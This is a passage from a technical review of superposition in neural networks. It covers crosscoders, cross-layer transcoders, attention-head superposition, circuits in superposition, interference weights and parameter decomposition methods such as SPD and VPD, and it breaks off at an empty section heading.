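1. Each latent has a separate reading direction for every layer. Its activation is zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ₁·h₁ + eᵢ₂·h₂ + … + bᵢ), where eᵢ₁ is the direction that latent *i* reads in layer 1 and bᵢ is a constant.
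2. Each latent also has a separate writing direction for every layer. The crosscoder rebuilds layer 1 as z₁d₁₁ + z₂d₂₁ + … plus a constant vector, and rebuilds the other layers in the same way with their own directions.
3. Training penalises the total error over all layers. It also penalises each latent's activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its writing directions.

A feature's direction can differ from layer to layer, so in a crosscoder something counts as one feature if it is active on the same inputs at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which Yun and colleagues required a feature to have the same direction at each layer.

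The main example of a crosscoder's benefit is a small circuit in which two features are present at five successive layers, and the network combines them into a third feature, present at the last three. Separate autoencoders for each layer would need 13 latents to describe this circuit, and many of the connections between latents would only show a feature causing itself one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would need three latents, one for each feature.

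"Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" compares one crosscoder for all layers with 18 separate autoencoders, one per layer, on the residual stream of an 18-layer language model. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, which combines the reconstruction error with the penalty on active latents. But it used training compute less efficiently, needing about twice as much to reach the same loss at large compute budgets. Training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 autoencoders that each have as many latents as the crosscoder, and so 18 times as many in total.

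The crosscoder's advantage is much clearer if one counts the active latents needed to describe all the layers together. A feature present at every layer counts once in the crosscoder and up to 18 times in the separate autoencoders.

These results don't show that several layers form a feature together, because features that only persist from layer to layer would give the crosscoder the same kind of advantage. Lindsey and colleagues conclude only that there is a good deal of redundant structure across layers.

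Lindsey and colleagues then looked at where individual latents were strong. Most had their longest writing direction at one layer, with shorter ones before and after. Some faded quickly, but many faded gradually and had writing directions of substantial length at most or all layers. The latents also had no typical span. When each latent was restricted to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss kept improving steadily as the window grew.

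They say this gradual formation is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with a feature that one layer produces and the next amplifies. They think circuit analysis would be the ideal way to distinguish the two explanations.

Most latents' directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the latent remained strong, so the stream was not simply carrying each feature forward unchanged. In a separate experiment comparing activations before an MLP with the MLP's output, many latents appeared in both, often along rather different directions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features along a new direction without changing them nonlinearly. A feature can therefore involve neurons in many layers because each layer passes it on, even if those layers did not compute it together.

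### Do crosscoder latents depend on many layers?

A latent that writes to many layers may still get its information from only one. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this in four language models, with crosscoders that covered eight sites in the middle of the residual stream. They summarise how evenly a latent is spread over the layers with the ratio

(sum of the latent's scores over all layers) / (its largest score at any one layer)

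With eight layers, this ratio is 1 if only one layer has a nonzero score and 8 if all the layers have equal scores. They use it with two kinds of score. For norm coherence, a layer's score is the length of the latent's writing direction at that layer. For functional coherence, they set that layer's activations to zero in the crosscoder's input and measure the proportional change in the latent's activation.

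For example, suppose a latent's writing directions have the same length in all eight layers. Removing one particular layer lowers the latent's activation by 90%, while removing any one of the other seven lowers it by 10%. Its norm coherence is 8, but its functional coherence is (0.9 + 7 × 0.1)/0.9, or about 1.8.

Standard crosscoders showed almost this pattern. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was about 2. The lengths of the writing directions are therefore a poor guide to which layers a latent relies on.

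Demou and colleagues give two reasons why a crosscoder latent may rely on one layer. The reading and writing directions for different layers are separate, unlinked parameters, and the training objective doesn't discourage a latent from relying on one layer. Their redesigned crosscoder, the fmxcoder, addresses the first problem by building every latent's directions from a smaller set of components shared across layers and latents. To address the second, training hides each layer's input with a probability of 5% but still requires the fmxcoder to reconstruct that layer, so a latent that relies on one layer does badly whenever that layer is hidden.

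Neither sharing components nor hiding layers raised a standard crosscoder's functional coherence on its own, but together they about doubled it. In Gemma 2 2B, the redesigned crosscoder's most evenly spread latents included one for US states and cities (functional coherence 6.9) and one for verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying" (7.1). Other latents, including detectors for digits and closing brackets, scored 1.0.

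The redesigned crosscoders also had 25–50% lower reconstruction error than standard ones, and their latents were better at classifying texts. But this second improvement doesn't seem to come from relying on more layers. The average classification score, F1, was highest in every model for the version that shared components but never hid any layers:

| Model | Standard crosscoder | Shared components only | Shared components and hidden layers |
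|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

In Pythia-410M, the version with the best score had about the same functional coherence as a standard crosscoder.

Functional coherence measures which layers the crosscoder reads, which may not be the layers that compute the feature. Suppose layer 2 writes a feature once and it persists at all eight sites. A crosscoder could read it perfectly from any one site, giving a coherence of 1. Hiding layers during training pushes the crosscoder to read from all eight, which would raise the coherence towards 8. Neither value shows how the language model formed the feature, so the low scores don't refute cross-layer superposition and the higher ones aren't evidence for it. The scores do show that a crosscoder latent isn't necessarily a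 cross-layer feature just because it writes to many layers.

Demou and colleagues reported results from one training run per version and did not test crosscoders that cover a model's full depth.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Crosscoders describe activations, but researchers also want to trace how one feature causes another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder for this. A transcoder is a sparse model that predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

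A cross-layer transcoder can represent the AND construction spread over six layers with a single latent. The latent detects at the first layer that A and B are both present, then adds about a sixth of the result to the predicted output of each of the six MLPs. A separate transcoder for each layer would need six latents for the same pair.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a trained cross-layer transcoder. The largest version gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of latents, matched the original less often.

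The 50% figure doesn't measure whether the replacement works in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may use different mechanisms, and Lindsey and colleagues had raised the same concern about using crosscoders to simplify circuits. A more specific concern is that the way cross-layer transcoders are rewarded in training can favour an account that skips steps.

The penalty that keeps latents sparse adds, for each latent,

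λ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the latent's activation, λ and *c* are constants, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all its writing directions joined end to end. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer has ‖dᵢ‖ = 1. If it writes such a vector to four layers, ‖dᵢ‖ is only 2, since √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The tanh function also levels off, so further increases cost even less. Extending an active latent to more layers is therefore much cheaper than activating a new latent in each of them. This is desirable if the layers really compute one feature together. The discount is just as large if a later layer computes something new from an earlier layer's result.

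A small network shows the problem. It has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 1 or −1. Two of the four neurons in its first MLP detect whether *a* and *b* differ, and the other two do the same for *c* and *d*. The second MLP has one neuron, which depends on those four outputs and is active only if *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*.

A transcoder could describe this network in either of these ways:

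- **Following the steps.** Four latents at the first layer and one at the second copy the five neurons. Each is active on a quarter of the 16 possible inputs, so an average of 1.25 latents are active at a time.
- **Using a lookup table.** At least one pair differs in 12 of the 16 inputs. Twelve latents at the first layer each recognise one of these inputs and write the correct outputs for both MLPs. At most one is active at a time, and the average is 0.75.

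Both reproduce the network's outputs exactly. The lookup table uses fewer active latents, so it scores better under a penalty that mostly counts them, but it implies that the second MLP computes nothing. When the sparsity penalty is strong enough, transcoders trained on this network learn a similar shortcut, predicting the second layer's output perfectly without using that layer's latents.

The intervention that distinguishes amplification from joint formation also exposes this error. If we block the first MLP's outputs from reaching the second, the network's final neuron stays inactive. But the lookup table implies that the final result should not change, because the table's latents read only the original inputs.

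How often this happens in language models is less clear. In GPT-2 Small, cross-layer transcoders activate over three times as many latents at the first layer as at many later ones, while comparable per-layer transcoders don't. One would expect this if early latents were taking over later steps. But nobody knows the true circuits, and some behaviour, such as reciting a memorised text, may really work like a lookup table.

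To address the general concern, Ameisen and colleagues test each account by changing the original model's activations along a latent's direction and comparing the effects with those the transcoder predicts. Across prompts, the results were generally consistent with their accounts qualitatively, with some deviations. Such tests can reveal a skipped step only if they disturb the right intermediate feature, and a transcoder that skips the step may have no latent for that feature.

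Removing latents one at a time is not very informative either. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single latent from cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 latents for Gemma and 255 for Llama had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy, so a latent with no effect on its own may still matter in combination with others.

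A shortcut that correctly predicts the model's outputs, including on new inputs, may be enough for some purposes. It is not enough if we want to know whether the model worked out an intermediate result or used a memorised answer, because the lookup table would lead us to the wrong conclusion.

Switching to Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder penalty might help. It adds up the length of each layer's vector, so four vectors of length 1 give a penalty of 4 instead of 2. Apart from the effect of the tanh, writing to a later layer would then add as much to the penalty as activating a new latent there, so skipping the layer would not reduce it. The drawback is that genuine cross-layer features would also be penalized more.

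### Superposition across attention heads

Attention heads are the closest analogue within one layer. For each token, a head assigns weights, called its attention pattern, to that token and the earlier ones. It then applies a fixed linear map to those tokens' vectors and takes the weighted sum of the results. All heads in a layer read the same stream and none reads another's output, so they operate exactly in parallel, whereas MLPs in different layers do so only under special conditions.

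Researchers use the term "attention head superposition" when one pattern of moving information needs several heads, or when heads share more patterns than there are heads. In Anthropic's first toy example, which turned out to be doubtful, researchers trained a small model on patterns such as "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A head that attends to the 0 passes on information from that token alone, which doesn't determine whether the model should predict 4 or 5. The task therefore seemed to need several heads, and the model learned more patterns than it had heads.

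In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), however, the researchers report that two heads can learn a large number of these patterns with no error:

| Input | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 occurred earlier, current token is 1 | Attends to the 1 and predicts 4 | Attends to the 0 and adds nothing | Predicts 4 |
| No earlier 0, current token is 1 | Attends to the 1 and predicts 4 | Attends to the 1 and cancels head 0 | No prediction |

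Head 0 always makes the prediction that would be right if 0 had occurred earlier, and head 1 cancels that prediction if 0 did not occur. The same two heads can do this for every current token. Trained models were messier. They divided the patterns between the heads, but the researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

The example also shows that having more patterns than heads doesn't imply superposition. A neuron outputs one number, but a head reads and writes many dimensions, so it can handle many patterns without any of them overlapping.

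Greenspan and Wynroe's *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes an alternative to Anthropic's task, in which several heads share a computation by attending to different earlier tokens. *Gated Attention Blocks* studies heads whose outputs reinforce or cancel each other, as head 1 cancels head 0 above, and proposes a new kind of attention layer that removes this interference in toy models.

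Anthropic studied the question again in 2024 with a model closer to the original experiments on superposition. The researchers generated five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern and linear map, and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with only two heads. The model learned how much of each feature to mix into each head. When the researchers plotted these amounts, the five features formed an arrangement much like those in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but only if the linear maps were sparse. The result shows that heads can share features much as dimensions do. However, the model received the five attention patterns as input and only had to combine them, whereas a head in a language model has to produce its pattern from the tokens.

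There is also some evidence from trained language models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent that is active inside questions starting with "Which". Three heads in the same layer each account for over 10% of the variance in its activation, and the heads together mostly move information from the word "Which". The heads form this feature jointly, but a single latent isn't enough to show that there are more features than the heads could hold separately.

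In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues ran a broader test. They trained a sparse model with 100,000 latents to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer, letting each latent use any mixture of the heads' attention patterns. They then trained a version in which each latent could use only one head. At the same error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active latents, and its latents more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The restricted version was bound to perform somewhat worse because it has fewer options, but such a large gap suggests that many patterns do involve several heads. Jermyn and colleagues describe the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

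They also looked for attention features that span layers. They took the value vectors, which hold the information that heads can pass on from each token, from layers 4 and 10 of the same transformer. At the same error, one sparse autoencoder trained on both layers together needed roughly half as many active latents as two separate autoencoders combined. They consider this significant evidence of cross-layer attention representations. But we would also expect this result if each feature persisted from layer 4 to layer 10 and heads in both layers read it, because the separate autoencoders would then count every feature twice.

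## Can a whole network be in superposition?

If a feature persists from layer 4 to layer 10, a researcher could count it once or twice. The choice doesn't change the number of features in either layer, but it can determine whether the network as a whole has more features than neurons.

### Counting a feature once or once per layer

A transformer with the shape of GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a residual stream of width 768, and 3,072 neurons in each MLP, or 36,864 MLP neurons in all. Suppose it represents 20,000 distinct features.

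| Comparison | Features | Dimensions or neurons | More features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site in the stream, if every feature is present there | 20,000 | 768 | Yes |
| One MLP, if every feature is present there | 20,000 | 3,072 | Yes |
| All MLPs, counting each feature once | 20,000 | 36,864 | No |
| All MLPs, counting each feature again in every layer | 240,000 | 36,864 | Yes |

The last two rows can describe the same network. Counting each feature in every layer multiplies the numbers of features and neurons by 12, so the ratio is still 6.5 features per neuron, the same as for one MLP. This count therefore adds nothing to the claim about a single layer. Counting each feature once gives a separate fact about the network, but the answer can be "no" even if every layer is in superposition.

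In the stream, a large enough total number of features does imply that at least one site holds more than 768. If the 12 sites after a layer each held at most 768 features, they could hold at most 12 × 768 = 9,216 distinct features in total. If all 20,000 features appear at one of these sites or another, at least one site must hold 1,667 or more.

Counting each feature once also requires a rule for when features in two layers are the same. A crosscoder counts them as one feature if they are active on the same inputs. This can give a much lower total than a rule that also requires them to have the same direction, because a feature's direction changes from layer to layer.

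We can't turn the limits for one site into limits for the network by replacing 768 with 9,216, because the 12 sites don't store information independently. For a given text, the activations after layer 1 determine all the later ones, so the later sites add no information, though they make some of the existing information easier to read. Shi and colleagues looked for a bound for the whole network in the literature and did not find one. Such a bound would have to specify what kind of decoder may read several layers at once.

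### A small network that simulates a larger one

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks simulate larger, sparser networks, which would have the same features but no interference. This idea avoids some of the difficulties above because it compares computations instead of totals.

The smaller network's weights have to encode the larger network's connections, which limits what the larger network can be. Suppose one step of the larger network connects 20,000 neurons to 20,000 others, which allows 400 million connections. One MLP in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights, or 37.7 million bits at 8 bits per weight. If each simulated connection also has an 8-bit strength, the MLP can encode at most about 2.2 million connections, because it also has to encode which neurons each one joins. That is about 110 connections per simulated neuron. Adler and Shavit use the same kind of counting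 argument for lists of ANDs. The larger network must therefore have few connections, or connections that follow a regular pattern, as well as few active neurons.

### Circuits in superposition

The "circuits in superposition" construction makes this idea more precise. It fits *T* small networks, called circuits, into one large network that can run any few of them at a time. The circuits can perform unrelated tasks, and they don't have to represent anything as single directions.

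In the simplest version, all the networks are plain MLPs with the same number of layers. Each circuit has *s* neurons per layer, the large network has *D*, and an input uses at most *z* circuits. The construction works as follows:

1. For each neuron of each circuit, choose a set of *r* neurons in the same layer of the large network. Sets for the same circuit don't overlap, and sets for different circuits share at most one neuron.
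2. Give all *r* neurons the input that the circuit's own neuron would have received.
3. Average their outputs to recover that neuron's output. Another circuit can disturb only one of the *r* neurons, so it shifts the average by at most 1/*r* of its own signal.
4. Choose new sets at each layer, so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other.

The large network's weight matrix is then a sum of *T* matrices, one for each circuit. The sharing resembles the random codes that Hänni and colleagues use to compute ANDs, but it works for any small network that tolerates some noise.

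Compared with a signal of size 1, the typical error in a circuit's output is about

√(z × T × s² / D²)

if we ignore constants and the slower growth of errors over many layers. To keep this small, *T* must stay well below D²/(z × s²). D² is the number of weights in one layer of the large network, and s² is the number in one layer of a circuit. The number of circuits that fit therefore grows with the number of weights, whereas giving every circuit its own neurons would allow only D/s circuits. Keeping the error small on every possible input is more demanding, and replaces *z* with z² × log *T*.

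For example, suppose the large network has 100,000 neurons per layer, each circuit has 10, and five circuits are in use at a time. The network can fit 10,000 circuits if each has its own neurons, or 200,000 if they share neurons with a typical error of 0.1. This saving depends on sparse use, because the error would be as large as the signal if an input used 500 of these circuits instead of five.

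Together, the 200,000 circuits have 2 million neurons per layer, 20 times as many as the large network that runs them. But they have only 20 million weights per layer, while the large network has 10 billion. In this sense, a whole network can be in superposition with respect to its neurons but not its parameters, because it can't carry out more independent operations than its parameters can specify.

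### The error in the first multi-layer argument

The first version of this construction was supposed to work over many layers, but its calculation of how errors pass from layer to layer was wrong. The problem comes from circuits that an input doesn't use. Their activations should be zero, but their weights are still part of the large matrix. At the first layer, the circuits in use leak small signals into the unused ones. At the next layer, the unused circuits' weights process these leaks and pass them back as noise.

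If nothing prevents this, each layer multiplies the error by about √(T × s/D). This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, which is the case the construction is designed for. In the example, the factor is √20, or about 4.5.

A later version fixed the problem by requiring unused circuits to output zero when their inputs are small. A negative bias can do this, because the ReLU then activates only if its input is large enough to overcome the bias. Noise can now return only through the small fraction of neurons in active circuits. The table shows the approximate error in the example's active circuits, whose signal has size 1.

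| Layer | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.17 |

A network with one computing layer, such as the 50-neuron network of Braun and colleagues, does not receive this returning noise. Experiments on such networks may therefore miss a constraint that shapes deeper networks. In preliminary tests, one-layer toy networks connected each circuit to only a few neurons after the experimenter added noise to the inputs, but not before.

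The repaired argument still shows only that suitable weights exist. It assumes that the circuits' weights are uncorrelated and that each input uses only a small fraction of the circuits, which may not be true of language. Its construction also keeps most neurons at zero, whereas MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active about 20% of the time. This doesn't rule out circuits in superposition, because active neurons can suppress noise too. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0 and above 1, so small errors in those ranges have no effect.

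### Interference in weights between features

If a trained network does simulate a larger one, a natural way to find the larger network is to compute the weights between its features. The virtual weight from one feature to another measures how strongly the first feature's direction affects the second through the weight matrices between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that superposition distorts these weights.

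The pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, with five features in two dimensions, shows how. Number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and suppose that a neuron in the next layer should respond to feature 1 or feature 2. It can do this by reading along the sum of their two directions and applying a ReLU. This gives the following virtual weights:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
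| Virtual weight to the neuron | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |

When only one feature is present, the neuron works perfectly because the ReLU sets negative readings to zero. The largest weight in absolute terms comes from feature 4, which is irrelevant to the neuron's task. This weight affects the output only when feature 4 occurs together with feature 1 or 2, and then it wrongly switches the neuron off. A researcher who ranked connections by size would conclude that the neuron's main input is inhibition from feature 4.

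Larger networks have the same problem. In the hypothetical transformer, 20,000 features in one layer and 20,000 in another have 400 million virtual weights between them. If the connection passes directly through a residual stream of width 768, the matrix of these weights has rank at most 768. The weights therefore can't vary independently, and training that sets the useful ones also changes many others.

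Size does not reliably distinguish useful weights from interference. Shi and colleagues report that Olah and colleagues compared their toy models with a one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues had studied in 2023. For one feature of that model, intended connections and interference overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. A toy model reproduced the overlap. Olah and colleagues describe their work as an informal note and have low confidence in it, but later measurements in a trained transformer are consistent with it. In that transformer, virtual weights that help the model and virtual weights that harm it both occur at every size.

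The difficulty is greatest when explaining a whole network. For one input, a researcher can ignore connections from absent features, which removes most of the interference. Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which trace the causes of one output. A researcher explaining the network's behaviour on all inputs has to deal with every virtual weight.

### From features to parts of the weights

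Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of a list of features. In the circuits construction, the large network's weights are a sum with one term per circuit. Parameter decomposition tries to recover such a sum from a trained network without knowing the circuits in advance.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in the same paper as the 50-neuron experiment. APD searches for components that add up to the trained weights. Each component should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and so reads and writes along only a few directions, and most components should be unnecessary for any one input. APD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one whose representations were spread over several layers.

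Each APD component is a full set of weights, so 1,000 components take as much memory as 1,000 copies of the network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call APD impractical because of its computational cost and its sensitivity to settings that researchers choose before training. Their method, SPD, uses much smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each lies within one weight matrix and has the form

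U × (V · x)

where *x* is the matrix's input. The subcomponent measures how far *x* extends along one direction, *V*, and writes that amount along another direction, *U*. A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can represent circuits whose features are in superposition.

SPD trains another network to predict how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then weakens or removes the unimportant ones at random and checks whether the original network's output changes.

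### What adversarial parameter decomposition minimises

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that random removal was too weak a test for language models. Even when the output survived random removals, an optimiser could find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal made the output worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses both random and deliberately harmful combinations during training. It minimises

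- the difference between the trained weights and the sum of the subcomponents
- the total importance of the subcomponents at each token
- the change in output when random or adversarial masks weaken the unimportant subcomponents
- a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use.

A mask can multiply a subcomponent with importance *g* by any number from *g* to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 is therefore always kept in full, while one with importance 0 can be kept in full, scaled down or removed.

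Testing many combinations rules out a useless solution. Suppose we invent a separate component for every training text, which gives the right output on that text and counts as unimportant on all others. We then add one more component to make the sum match the trained weights. Each text needs only one important component and every output is correct, but the result is a lookup table, and we learn nothing about the network from it. VPD penalises this lookup table because switching other texts' components back on would ruin the output. The cross-layer transcoders had a similar shortcut.

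The frequency penalty helps separate circuits that the method might otherwise combine. In one toy construction, 64 circuits fit into layers of width 21, and only one is active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same starting or target neurons, so each group's weights add up to a rank-one matrix. Splitting this matrix doesn't change the number of active subcomponents, which is one either way. The frequency penalty still favors splitting it, because the penalty is larger for one subcomponent active half the time than for two that are each active a quarter of the time.

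### Components that span layers

A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, but we can treat it as a set of weights for the whole network that is zero in every other matrix. Adding subcomponents from several matrices then gives a component that spans several layers, though we still have to choose which ones to add.

Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same tokens. They choose the groups that give the shortest description of what the network uses. Merging two subcomponents shortens the description when both are in use, because it names one group instead of two, but lengthens it when only one is in use, because it still describes both. A constant, α, sets how much length each subcomponent adds. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, two equally common subcomponents would be merged if each is important at least 60% of the times that the other is.

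This rule can't detect a circuit whose parts work at different tokens, as when one part marks a word and another part detects that mark at a later token. The researchers did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups in their analysis, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. VPD clearly defines a component that spans the network, but most of the published results concern parts of single matrices.

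### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a stream of width 768. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 weight matrices, excluding the token embeddings. After training, 9,972 had more than negligible importance, and the model used an average of 205 of them per token.

Separate runs allowed between half and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use, measured with a different test of which subcomponents count, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders for the same model, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the number allowed. The more stable total is an advantage for anyone who wants to count a network's parts, because it depends less on how many the researcher allows, but it doesn't show that these subcomponents are the only correct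 parts.

The total also isn't obviously larger than the space available. Each of the 24 matrices has rank at most 768, for a combined maximum of 18,432. In the second layer, VPD found 386 subcomponents across the four attention matrices and 462 across the two MLP matrices. Both counts are below 768, so no matrix in this layer had more subcomponents than it has dimensions to read from or write to. The layer's activations could still be in superposition, because the residual stream also carries the outputs of other layers, and one subcomponent may handle several features. Some subcomponents appeared to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input along *V* was positive or negative.

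The important subcomponents reproduce the model only approximately. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and the sum of all the subcomponents has a loss of 2.72. Keeping only those with importance above zero at each token raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The unimportant subcomponents therefore contain a good deal of what the model learned in the rest of its training. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts which subcomponents are important has over 500 million weights, several times as many as the original model.

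In the attention layers, most subcomponents spanned several heads. Two of them together made heads attend to the tokens just before the current one, and removing one of the two reduced this attention in more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that perform more computations than there are heads sharing them, so a computation spread across several heads doesn't automatically qualify.

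Both of these subcomponents were important at over 96% of tokens. A comment on the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. Like the circuits construction, parameter decomposition depends on each token using only a small share of the circuits.

### Failure under adversarial removal

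Some combinations of subcomponents that VPD marked as unimportant have a large effect on the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition by using an optimiser to search for the most harmful mask, changing only subcomponents marked as unimportant. They measured the effect by the KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions don't change. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a KL divergence below 11.

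But requiring a perfect score would be unreasonable if the network has circuits in superposition. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each shift an output up or down at random by 0.001. Their total is typically about 0.1, which the network can tolerate. If an optimiser removes every circuit that shifts the output down, the total becomes about 5. The output then changes completely, even though the removed circuits weren't doing anything useful on that input.

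To limit this effect, the test uses the same choices for all 128 texts in a batch, so the optimiser can't adapt them to the noise in a single text. The failure at 320 steps is therefore probably not an accident of one input. The researchers suspect that much better robustness is possible, but they can't say how much a decomposition needs. They suggest it should be robust enough that the removals people want to make in practice, such as deleting knowledge about biology, don't have unexpected effects on other inputs.

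The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls parameter decomposition more or less ready for use at scale on models people care about. That seems optimistic given the adversarial results, though those results don't show that larger models would be harder to decompose. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the method separates a network's intended connections from interference in a case where both are known. They also report that Olah and colleagues question whether mechanisms add up linearly in the weights. Mechanisms do so by design in the circuits construction, but they may not in trained networks.

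### Features at several ages in a recurrent network

In a transformer, we can at least choose whether to count a feature once or once per layer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a single state vector, which it updates with the same weights at every step. To remember a feature, the network must store both the feature and the number of steps since it occurred in that state.

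Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Sharma and colleagues (2026) on a task that requires only memory. At each step, the network has to output the input from τ steps earlier. It must therefore keep every feature at ages 0 to τ, which makes

d × (τ + 1)

combinations of feature and age for *d* features. With five features and a delay of three steps, there are 20. A state with five dimensions could hold the features themselves on separate axes, but not all 20 combinations.

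A feature in a recurrent network can interfere with itself. In a linear recurrent network, each update multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds the new input, so a feature that enters along one direction lies along a different direction one step later. The state is the sum of these directions for all the features that have occurred so far. The output should respond to the direction a feature has τ steps after it enters, but not to its directions at other ages.

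A ReLU helps in the same way as it does for two opposite features in one dimension. For a delay of one step, even a single number can serve as the state. Let each update multiply the state by −0.3 and add −3.33 if the feature is present. One occurrence of the feature then produces these states:

| Age of the feature | State | Output after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
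| 2 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The output is almost exactly right if the feature is rare. If the feature occurs twice in a row, the second occurrence pushes the state below zero and the network misses the first.

Sharma and colleagues separate these two sources of error. If a feature occurs with a small probability *p*, the error from one occurrence at the wrong age is proportional to *p*, and the error from two occurrences at different ages is proportional to *p*². For rare features, preventing single occurrences from producing an output too early or too late therefore matters most. With a ReLU, the best arrangement places the ages at which an output is not yet due on the opposite side from the direction that the output reads. Trained linear networks came close to this arrangement, and each feature's direction spiralled as the feature aged. Networks with a ReLU in the update could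 also erase old inputs.

Much of this analysis used two-dimensional states. With no delay, the best networks kept five features in the same pentagon as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. They kept three features with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and only one with a longer delay. They usually kept a feature at all the required ages or dropped it altogether.

At delays of zero, one, two and three steps, the network's two-dimensional state has to hold 5, 6, 6 and 4 combinations of feature and age, so there are always more combinations than dimensions. Counting combinations is better than counting features alone, because the network must distinguish a feature that is due now from the same feature due later. If we count only features, the longer delays appear to remove superposition, since one or two features fit into two dimensions without overlap. Depending on the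 experiment, only about 8% to 54% of these small trained networks had the arrangements that Sharma and colleagues analysed, and nobody has shown how common they are in wider networks.

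## What evidence supports each definition?

In the toy networks above, researchers chose the features or circuits themselves, so they could check directly whether a definition applied. Nobody can check this directly in a trained language model. Experiments on these models usually test one property of one candidate feature, such as whether a probe can read it, and researchers have to infer superposition from the result. How well the result supports that inference depends on which definition they mean.

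### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues separate six claims that an experiment might support. The table applies them to the feature "this text is in French" at one activation site.

| Claim | What it would take to support it |
|---|---|
| The feature is encoded | Some decoder guesses whether the text is French better than one that ignores the activations |
| It is readable | A decoder of a stated kind estimates the feature to a stated accuracy |
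| Its direction is identified | A method that sees only activations finds the feature's direction, apart from its sign and length |
| A substitute preserves it | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation vector |
| The network uses it | Removing or adding the feature changes the output by the route the researcher proposed |
| It is part of a correct mechanism | The researcher's account predicts new experiments, including their effects inside the network |

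Not every one of these claims implies those above it. A substitute can also preserve every output and still describe the computation incorrectly, as the lookup tables in cross-layer transcoders showed.

A probe can read a feature from a network without anyone knowing what the feature is. Gurnee and colleagues searched unsuccessfully for neurons that detect falsehood, using true and false completions of factual statements. Probes limited to a few neurons did poorly, but one using about 1,024 neurons reached 90% accuracy at the best layer. The researchers think this probe detects something like the confusion that goes with an unexpected completion, rather than falsehood.

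Each definition requires evidence for a different combination of these claims. The counting definition requires evidence of more than *m* separately represented features at one site, which no experiment on a single feature can provide. The overlap-and-recovery definition requires both accurate readings and known directions. For computational superposition, researchers must also show that the neurons produce the features and that the network uses them.

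### A polysemantic neuron with nothing in superposition

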